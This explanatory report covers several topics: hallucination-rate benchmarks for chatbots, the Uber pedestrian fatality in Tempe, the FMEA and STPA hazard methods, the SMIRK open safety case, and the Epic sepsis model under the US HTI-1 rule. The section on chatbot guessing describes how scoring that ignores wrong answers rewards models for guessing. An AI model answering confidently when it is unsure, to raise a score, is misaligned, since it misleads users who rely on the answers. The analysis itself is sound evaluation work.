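*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way for a person to use a set is not fully defined. For example, a doctor who uses the model for ovarian tumours with a threshold of 10% needs to know whether the probability of malignancy is above or below 10%. If the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 5%, malignancy could have a probability of 6% or 60% when the set is "benign or malignant". The set correctly shows that the diagnosis is uncertain, but it does not give the doctor enough information to decide whether to operate. A calibrated probability is more useful for that decision.

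### How often chatbots guess

A chatbot can also decline to answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how often models do so with a set of factual questions on subjects including law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false.

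Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on November 17, reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort settings. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

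The company also publishes accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Readers can use these to estimate what a user would see after asking 100 of the questions. The figures below are rounded.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of right and wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
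| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | About 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. Argon is wrong least often but leaves about half of the questions without a full answer. A lawyer who cannot check every citation might prefer Argon, while someone looking for leads to verify might prefer Fable. Even a model with little knowledge can have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest, at 8%.

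Guessing has not declined steadily. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy and corrected ambiguous ones. GPT-6 Astra's rate was almost the same on the new set, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, guessed more. Carbon also guesses more than Argon, although its accuracy is 10 points higher. But leading models are much more accurate now than when the test launched in November 2025. At that time, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

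A test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal encourages guessing, because a wrong answer scores no worse than a refusal. The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so a model with a probability p of being right gains p − (1 − p) on average by answering, which is positive only when p is above 50%. If a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a right one is good, as it might be for a drug dose, the model should answer only when p is above 90%. Ranking models by net score may therefore favour one that guesses too readily for use in a hospital.

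### Whether showing confidence improves decisions

The experiments give reasonable support to the claim that showing uncertainty can improve decisions, and they suggest it is likely to do so when users can act on it. Kim's participants could look up the medical question elsewhere, and people with prediction sets had specific alternatives to consider. A user with no time to check and no other source can do little with "I'm not sure" except ignore it or give up.

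Numbers are arguably less vague than words, and they make it easier to check afterwards whether the system was calibrated. But the person making the decision may still misunderstand them. Kim and colleagues cite research in which even experts misread numerical and visual displays of uncertainty, and trained biologists mixed up AlphaFold's colours and scales in their papers.

All these experiments were also too short to show whether, over months, people learn which phrases to trust or stop noticing them. Microsoft, where most of Kim's co-authors worked, recommends first-person expressions of doubt in its design guidance. But it warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises developers to test them with a system's actual users. A developer could do this with little effort by recording how often users accept right and wrong answers with and without the expression of doubt.

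The developer would also need to store the model's probability with each answer so that people could investigate it later. AlphaFold's scores stay in the same file as the structure, so anyone can check years later whether a biologist relied on a region with very low confidence. A saved chat normally contains only the words, so if a chatbot gave bad medical advice in a confident tone, the transcript would not show whether the model had assigned the answer a probability of 95% or 30%.

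## Pedestrian detection, a fatal crash and a published safety case

Self-driving test cars store their software's guesses about the objects around them. After one of these cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, investigators used those guesses to work out why it had not braked. Engineers have methods for finding such failures before they hurt anyone, and a Swedish project has published a complete safety case for a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians.

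### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. An employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

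The system used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Not moving | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Not moving | None |
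| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Not moving | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency, holds back braking |
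| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm, plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator turns the wheel |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever an object's classification changed, the system discarded its earlier positions. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, so the system predicted they would stay where they were. As a result, it repeatedly predicted that the woman would stand still or travel along the next lane as she walked into the path of the car.

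Uber had also not programmed the system to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk. The system could still have predicted such a crossing from the woman's movement, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people crossed in such places. Its training prepared operators for these pedestrians, and operators told the NTSB that they had encountered them on test drives.

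When the system recognised the emergency, it held back braking for one second. Uber designed this delay so that the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the vehicle gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

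Removing the one-second delay alone would have helped very little, because Uber had also limited how hard the system could brake, to 7 m/s², and how fast the braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. At that rate, reaching the maximum takes 1.4 seconds, but only 1.2 seconds remained. Based on the logged speeds, the car was then about 22 metres from the woman. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within both limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph, or to about 23 mph with the build-up limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber later adopted.

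The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate the system's performance somewhat.

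### What investigators could and could not reconstruct

The timeline comes from data recorded by the driving system. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document, Uber also supplied a playback of the sensor information at the investigators' request. Volvo's separate recorders confirmed the car's movements but did not record how the system classified objects, so the investigators relied on Uber's data for the classifications.

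Other records contradicted the operator, who said that she had been using the car's tablet moments before the crash. The tablet's log showed no interaction during the last 19 minutes, and a streaming service's records showed that a television programme had been playing on her phone throughout the trip. Video from inside the car showed her looking down for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

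The logs show much less about why Uber built the system this way. Uber told investigators after the crash that the one-second delay was there because false alarms might cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. A decision record from the time could have shown who approved the delay, how common false alarms were and whether anyone had considered a shorter delay. The NTSB also notes that Uber had already planned some of the technical changes it made after the crash, but does not say which, so readers can't tell whether Uber already knew that discarding an object's path was dangerous.

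Company records and interviews showed weak safety management. Uber's self-driving group had over 1,000 staff but no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. The head of operations was responsible for safety but had no experience in safety management. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

Supervisors rarely watched the videos of operators at work. Uber kept records only of checks that found a violation, so it could not show how often it had checked. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber therefore had written evidence that operators sometimes failed at the task its emergency design depended on.

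The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The agency does not assign legal blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. The NTSB is a forum in Bovens's terms, but another body would have to impose any formal penalty.

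Uber's revised software keeps an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, allows for people crossing anywhere and no longer delays braking. Volvo's emergency braking system now stays enabled. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is good evidence that Uber fixed the failure in Tempe, but weak evidence about other situations, because the developers knew what the test would contain.

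### Scoring a failure in advance

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a way to look for such problems before an accident. Engineers have used it on the space shuttle and in US nuclear power plants. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team lists everything a system must do and asks how each function could go wrong. The team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood of occurrence and detection, and multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number.

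The example below shows one row of an analysis vertically. It describes the failure in Uber's path prediction, but the scores are invented.

| Column | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Function | Predict where each object is going |
| Failure mode | The system loses an object's earlier positions |
| Effect | The car does not brake for someone crossing the road |
| Severity | 9 |
| Cause | The system treats a reclassified object as new |
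| Occurrence | 4 |
| Current control | Operators report odd behaviour |
| Detection | 7 |
| Risk priority number | 9 × 4 × 7 = 252 |
| Action | Replay recorded drives and flag every moving object whose classification changes |
| New detection score | 3 |
| New risk priority number | 9 × 4 × 3 = 108 |

Here, a high detection score means that the team is unlikely to notice the failure in time. Rismani and colleagues describe the opposite scale, from least to most likely to be detected. That scale doesn't make sense if higher numbers mean more risk, because better detection would raise the risk number.

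Multiplying the scores can mislead even when the scale is right. The scores are ranks, so they put failures in order but do not measure the distance between them. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but not necessarily three times as bad. If each step up in the occurrence rank means a failure is ten times as common, moving from 4 to 5 still raises the product by only a quarter.

The order of the products can also depend on how the scales are numbered, which is arbitrary. Suppose that, on scales from 1 to 10, a potentially fatal failure scores 10, 2 and 5, and a minor nuisance scores 4, 4 and 6. Their products are 100 and 96, so the potentially fatal failure ranks first. If the scales ran from 0 to 9, the same judgements would give 9 × 1 × 4 = 36 and 3 × 3 × 5 = 45, and the nuisance would rank first.

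Replaying recorded drives makes the fault easier to find, but the danger on the road stays the same until somebody corrects the software, so the fall from 252 to 108 also doesn't mean that risk fell by 57%. It would be safer to review every failure that could kill someone, whatever its product, and to use the scores only to decide what to examine first. The written causes and controls are probably more useful than the product, because a later reader can check them.

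### When every part works as designed

Uber's system reported no sensor or system faults during the trip. An analysis that looks only for broken parts could have missed the danger. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) instead studies how the parts of a system control one another, including the people. According to Rismani and colleagues, it has four steps:

1. Identify the losses to prevent, such as a death.
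2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives each command and what feedback comes back.
3. Find unsafe control actions, by asking when a command would be dangerous if it were missing, wrong or badly timed.
4. Work out the scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action.

For the command to brake hard, the third step might give these results:

| Problem | Unsafe control action in the Uber car |
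| --- | --- |
| Missing | The system does not brake hard because it can no longer avoid the collision |
| Wrong | The system brakes hard for an object that is not there, and another car hits it from behind |
| Badly timed | The system waits one second before braking |

The fourth step leads from the software to the company. The system waits because the designers expect the operator to brake. The operator may be looking at a phone and gets no alert when the wait begins. Supervisors are supposed to keep operators attentive but rarely watch the videos that would show whether operators are paying attention. Each arrangement may seem tolerable if the others work, and an analysis that examines one component at a time can easily miss how they combine.

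The right diagram is easy to draw after a crash, when analysts know what went wrong. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so a team with a long list still has to decide what to fix first. FMEA could have found some of the same problems if the analysts had treated a design choice, such as the one-second delay, as a possible failure. The two methods complement each other, but neither can correct for a team's assumption that the operator will always be watching.

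Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies in the summer of 2022 to find out whether these methods would suit machine learning. They concluded that FMEA and STPA could help structure the assessment of social and ethical risks, such as unfair treatment of a group, but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. The participants were giving first reactions to a description of the methods, and only two were engineers. The study is better evidence about whether companies would accept the methods than about whether the methods prevent harm. An earlier study of eight practitioners, by Martelaro and colleagues, concluded more pessimistically that existing hazard-analysis tools could not readily support machine learning and that teams lacked incentives to use them.

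An internal audit can give a team a reason to do this work and keep the results. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes one with five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection (gathering documents such as datasheets and model cards), testing and reflection. The stages each produce documents, among them an FMEA, which together form a report that the company can use to decide whether to launch the system. The auditors work for the company, so they can see internal files that outsiders can't, but their employer can overrule them or keep the report secret. At Uber, internal auditors could have checked the assumption that an operator would brake in time against the list of phone violations.

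### SMIRK, a safety case that anyone can read

A safety case uses the results of such analyses to argue that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published what they believe is the first completely open safety case for a machine-learning component in a driver-assistance system. SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians, and it exists only in a simulator. Swedish research institutes and companies worked on it for two years and released the code, data and safety case.

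The published safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York. The method's six stages cover the scope of the case, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. A team using it produces 34 items of evidence and argument, including documents, datasets and the model.

#### Operating environment

Borg and colleagues deliberately chose an easy environment for their safety case, a single-lane country road between open fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. The car drives at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed. The safety case does not cover a city street at night, where the Tempe crash happened.

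The team identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian, and "ghost braking" for something that is not a pedestrian. It rated the first as easy to control because the driver can brake. Uber had made a similar assumption about its operators. The assumption is more reasonable for SMIRK, whose driver is driving the car and not just supervising a computer, but a driver who comes to rely on the system may pay less attention.

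The requirements include identifying pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy. The team took the 93% figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked in simulations that it was suitable for SMIRK, but did not derive it from an acceptable number of injuries. The record therefore includes the figure's source but only limited grounds for thinking that 93% is safe enough.

#### Data requirements

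The data requirements fall into four groups. The images must be relevant to the road environment, cover it completely, be balanced and be accurately labelled. For example, they must show pedestrians at distances of 10 to 100 metres, at every angle and at speeds from standing still to 15 km/h. A table links each data requirement to the safety requirements it supports, so a reader can see why it is there.

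The simulator had eight human figures. The team ran each through 616 scenarios and also ran 100 scenarios with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, objects for which the car should not brake. The team trained the detector on only three of the figures: a casually dressed man, a man in business clothes and a woman in smart casual clothes. The final test used three others: a businesswoman, a boy and a male construction worker. This is stricter than testing the detector on new pictures of the figures it was trained on.

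Scripts made the data easy to produce and reproduce. But a simulated scene contains only what somebody adds to it, and Borg and colleagues warn that the examples of non-pedestrians have very little variety. A car that correctly ignores a pyramid might still mistake a deer or a road sign for a pedestrian and brake.

#### Detector and out-of-distribution check

When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a neural network called YOLOv5. The network draws a box around each pedestrian it detects and gives the box a confidence score. The team set the confidence threshold at 0.448 to keep false detections below the required limit on the development data.

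The tests also measure whether the box is in the right place:

overlap score = area shared by the predicted and true boxes / total area covered by the two boxes

A score of at least 0.5 counts as a correct detection. If the network finds a pedestrian but draws a box that is much too small, the test records a false detection, although braking would be the right response. The team had to spend considerable time making sure its members understood these terms the same way.

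An out-of-distribution check then looks for objects unlike those in the training data. It uses an autoencoder, a second neural network that compresses the part of the image around the object and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder was trained on the training images, so it should rebuild familiar objects more accurately than unfamiliar ones. If the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the object and does not brake for it.

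The check was unreliable at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. It also decided that SMIRK should never reconsider a rejected object. If SMIRK wrongly rejected a pedestrian in one image, it would therefore ignore that person in all later images. Uber's system had the opposite fault, because it kept too little information about the woman in Tempe.

#### Test results

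The final test used 208,884 images. Engineers from Infotiv, a company that had not helped develop the model, led the testing.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirements, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

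The detector alone produced too many false detections, and the check solved this. But it also raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, adding nine misses for each of the 307 false detections it removed within 80 metres. Many of these misses would be harmless if SMIRK recognised the person in the next image, a tenth of a second later, but the rule against reconsidering a rejection makes them more serious.

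Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 involved the construction worker, 203 the boy and 13 the businesswoman. The autoencoder may have classed work clothes as unfamiliar because none of the three training figures wore them. The safety case's log of known errors covers partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the check's weakness at close range. It has no entry for the construction worker, although road workers are among the people most likely to be standing on a country road.

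Another problem is that the results for five-image sequences are compared with a looser limit than the written requirement. The requirement allows SMIRK to miss a pedestrian in more than one image in at most 1% of sequences, but the limit used in the comparison is 3%. With the check, 2.3% of sequences failed, so SMIRK met the looser limit but not the written requirement. Borg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it met all the requirements.

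The team also tested the whole system in simulated drives. They selected 25 scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions with a pedestrian, so that every pair of conditions was covered. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away and was hit at almost the car's original speed of 16 metres per second, or 36 mph. This still counted as a pass because the test required only that SMIRK start braking. SMIRK did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with geometric shapes.

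#### The argument

The safety case connects this evidence to its main claim, that the pedestrian-recognition component meets its safety requirements in the stated environment. Diagrams break the claim down into smaller ones until each rests on specific evidence:

| Claim | Main evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The safety requirements address the hazards | A hazard workshop and a formal inspection by reviewers from the partner organisations |
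| The data are good enough | Data requirements, generation scripts and statistical checks |
| The team developed the model appropriately | A development log and internal tests |
| The model meets the requirements | The final test on images that the developers had not used |
| The requirements still hold once the model is in the car | Simulated drives, the error log and the out-of-distribution check |

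A critic can use this structure to see which claims a mistake would undermine. If the correct limit for failed sequences is 1%, the claim that the model meets its requirements fails, and so does the main claim. The team would have to improve the check or justify a looser requirement. The data and the simulated drives would still be useful evidence, but they could not support the main claim on their own.

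The safety case discloses less about who did what. Borg and colleagues report that industry partners were very reluctant to be named in anything that might suggest liability, even for a system that is not allowed in real cars. The project therefore removed most of the details of individual partners' contributions, so readers can see the reasons for many decisions but often not which organisation made them.

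### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

Critics object that a safety case encourages its writers to start from the conclusion that a system is safe and then collect supporting evidence. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, has argued that engineers should look for evidence that a system is unsafe, because people tend to find what they are looking for. The objection also applies to developers' risk assessments of their own language models.

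In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that a plane that had flown for so long must be safe.

SMIRK's safety case partly supports the objection. The looser limit for failed sequences and the missing entry for the construction worker both favour the conclusion in the paper's title. There is no sign that either was deliberate, but a team trying to prove that SMIRK was unsafe would probably have noticed them. Although Infotiv led the tests of the model, three of the paper's authors decided whether the system had passed two of the requirements tests.

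Defenders of safety cases can reply that any safety assessment may be biased, and that an explicit argument at least makes the bias easier to find. Anyone who compares SMIRK's published requirements with its results can see both problems, which a short statement that SMIRK had passed its tests would have hidden. This is a good defence of SMIRK's safety case, but it is weaker for a confidential one that only the company and its consultants can read.

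Another reply is that a team can build opposition into the process by setting the limits before testing, having a separate group argue that the system is unsafe, and listing the findings that would defeat each claim. For Uber, one claim would have been that an operator will brake when the software does not. The 18 phone violations were evidence against that claim, and a critic with access to the company's files could have found them before the crash. These measures depend on critics with enough time and independence, and on managers willing to delay a launch.

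A regulator can also act as the critic. At the time of the Tempe investigation, US guidance asked developers of self-driving cars for voluntary safety self-assessments, which the government did not evaluate. Only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB recommended making the self-assessments compulsory and having the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, judge whether each developer's safeguards were adequate.

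## The sepsis alert and the US rule on model cards in hospitals

In January 2025 the US government began requiring vendors of certified health-record software to give hospitals information about predictive tools much like that in a model card. It will drop the requirement on December 28, 2026. One of the most widely used tools is an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, outside researchers found it far less accurate than its vendor's documents had suggested.

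### The first Epic model

Epic Systems sells patient-record software to many US hospitals. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores a patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 by adding up weighted facts about the patient. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic owned the formula, so most of what doctors knew about the model's accuracy came from the company.

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%. The hospital's threshold was a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. At that threshold the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%, but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. The other figures follow from these:

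- Sepsis cases caught: 2,552 − 1,709 = 843
- Recall: 843/2,552 = 33%
- Precision: 843/6,971 = 12%

The AUC was 0.63, while Epic's documentation had given 0.76 to 0.83. The review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* also notes that the result was worse than those reported earlier. The alert also seldom gave doctors a useful warning. Only 183 of the patients it caught had sepsis that doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

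The burden on staff depended on how they used the alerts. If they examined each patient once, at the first alert, they would check about eight patients for every one with sepsis. If they responded to every high score and looked for sepsis in the next four hours, they would handle about 109 alerts per true case, according to *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI tools for the disease.

### How two tests of one model can disagree

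Epic's figures could have been correct for the test it ran. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests three reasons for the gap: the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, developers had compared its scores with nonclinical labels, and it did not transfer well between hospitals.

Nonclinical labels include the diagnosis codes that hospitals enter for billing. Staff assign these codes knowing how the stay turned out, and are more likely to record sepsis if a doctor recognised and treated it. Those cases tend to be the obvious ones, which are also easier for a model to find, so a test based on codes can make the model look better. A clinical definition instead relies on the patient's measurements and treatment. One common version, Sepsis-3, requires signs of organ failure close to the time of a suspected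 infection. Researchers usually infer the suspicion from a doctor's orders for antibiotics and a culture, which is a laboratory test for microbes.

The time of scoring matters at least as much. Suppose a doctor orders antibiotics at 10 a.m. and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 1 p.m. The model's score rises from 3 at 9 a.m. to 9 at 10:15 a.m. because the model treats the antibiotic order as a sign of sepsis. A test that counts every score before 1 p.m. records a success with almost three hours' warning, while one that counts only scores from before the doctor acted records a miss.

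In 2024 Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, measured this effect on the first Epic model. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted scores from the entire hospital stay and 0.62 when they stopped once a patient met the criteria for sepsis. Before doctors ordered a blood culture, the model was hardly better than guessing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the model have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across hospitals and methods.

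A hospital that read "AUC 0.76 to 0.83" therefore needed to know how Epic had defined sepsis and which scores it had counted. Without those two facts, it could not tell whether the alert would warn doctors of sepsis before they suspected it or only flag cases they already suspected.

### What version 2 improved

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and hospitals can adjust it using their own past patient records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had all made this adjustment. For comparison, they set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the test.

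| Health system | AUC | Sepsis rate in the test | Threshold for 60% recall | Precision | Sepsis cases left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version did better than the original at every site. On the same patients, the original had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and precision from 7% to 14%. Part of the improvement might be an artefact, because only the new version was sending alerts. If an alert prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, those orders could help the patient meet the study's definition of sepsis, and the alert would then count as correct. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, so the effect was probably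 small.

A hospital can't simply copy another's alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its threshold at 14, while Emory could set it at 37. MetroHealth had a higher AUC than Oregon but lower precision. Sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth, so a larger share of its alerts were false.

The last column affects how to read the 60%. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if basic blood count results are not back. The study therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. With those patients included, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases in time at Michigan (0.6 × 0.7) and about 54% at Emory. A product document that reported a recall of 60% without stating this exclusion would be misleading.

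Staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces their number, but the remaining alerts are no more accurate. The study was not designed to test whether the model saves lives.

Epic's own tests had produced AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, close to the results at the four sites. But for these figures Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees in February 2025, which readers cannot consult. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original despite the poor result published for it.

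### The 31 source attributes

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to the law firm Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In January 2024 ONC published the HTI-1 rule, which added conditions for predictive tools such as sepsis alerts and readmission-risk scores.

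From January 1, 2025, a vendor that supplied such a tool with its certified software had to give users 31 facts about it, called source attributes, which fall into four groups. The descriptions had to be in plain language and available on the screen or through a link, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association.

| Group | What the vendor had to describe | What a hospital could learn about a sepsis alert |
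| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose and limits (10 attributes) | Developer and funder, type of output, intended patients and users, role in decisions, unsuitable uses, known risks | Whether its scores are unreliable before the first blood count |
| Validity (8) | Choice of training data and its relevance to the place of use, outside tests and who ran them, accuracy, effects on patients | Whether anyone had tested it in another hospital, and how much accuracy fell |
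| Fairness (7) | Use of data such as race and sex, make-up of the training and test data, steps against bias, results by group | Whether it misses more cases in a group that the hospital often treats |
| Maintenance (6) | Monitoring of accuracy and fairness, results in local data, schedule for updates and corrections | Whether the vendor would notice if accuracy fell after a change in laboratory tests |

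The rule also required vendors to analyse the risks of their tools, take steps to reduce them, set policies for the data and publish a summary of these practices. ONC did not set a minimum accuracy. It wanted buyers to judge for themselves whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe, according to *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* from AHIMA, an association of health-record professionals.

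The attributes came partly from earlier work on sepsis. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) had created Model Facts, a short label for its own sepsis prediction model, Sepsis Watch. According to DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, the federal rule cited the label several times, and DIHI later expanded it to cover the required attributes.

Some of the attributes could expose a serious mistake. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues found that an algorithm used across the United States was much less likely to recommend Black patients for extra care than White patients who were equally ill. It predicted the cost of a patient's care, and hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of need. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them. HTI-1 would have required the vendor to describe the output, and "predicted cost" would have given a careful buyer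 reason to ask questions.

The list was less likely to reveal the faults of the first Epic model. Vendors had to disclose whether a tool used demographic, social and certain health-status data, but the list did not specifically mention other inputs, such as antibiotic orders. It also had no separate item for how the developer had defined the disease. A vendor could have filled in every attribute truthfully and reported an AUC of 0.80 without disclosing the antibiotic input or the disease definition, both of which a hospital needed to interpret that score. A conscientious vendor could have included them under known limitations or in its account of outside tests.

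Another gap affected tools made by other companies. ONC had proposed that the software clearly indicate when these tools' attributes were missing, but it did not adopt this, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*.

### What hospitals had before, and what they did with the cards

Vendors' documentation was incomplete before the rule. In 2022, Lu and colleagues compared the documentation for 12 of Epic's prediction models with items from 15 sets of reporting guidelines. A typical document covered about two-fifths of the items that applied to it.

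Hospitals often relied on these vendors without checking their models. Nong and colleagues reported in 2025 that 65% of US hospitals in a national survey used predictive models, mostly from the company that supplied their records software. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on local patients and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to have run these tests. A small hospital without data scientists probably had the most to gain from a vendor's test results and the least ability to interpret them.

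The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, designed a model card to make the information easier to use. The card resembles a nutrition label and covers uses, warnings, training data, steps to reduce bias, and measures of usefulness, fairness and safety. A developer could use it to meet much of the federal requirement, and a hospital could ask companies that the rule did not cover to complete it too.

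In a letter to the federal government, the California Department of Justice (2026) cites evidence that hospitals wanted such cards. About 90% of the more than 150 responses the coalition collected from its members in March 2025 rated transparency as important. The coalition also introduced its card in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente. However, members of a coalition for responsible AI are likely to favour transparency, and some respondents were technology companies and academics. The letter does not report how many people in the 36 systems opened a card, or whether any hospital rejected or changed a tool because of one.

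There is even less evidence about the federal attributes. Neither ONC's argument for abolishing them nor California's reply includes a count of how often anyone opened them or how many vendors filled them in properly. Software can easily record when someone opens a page, but HTI-1 did not require vendors to publish those numbers, so the government had no routine way to find out whether its rule was working.

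### The repeal

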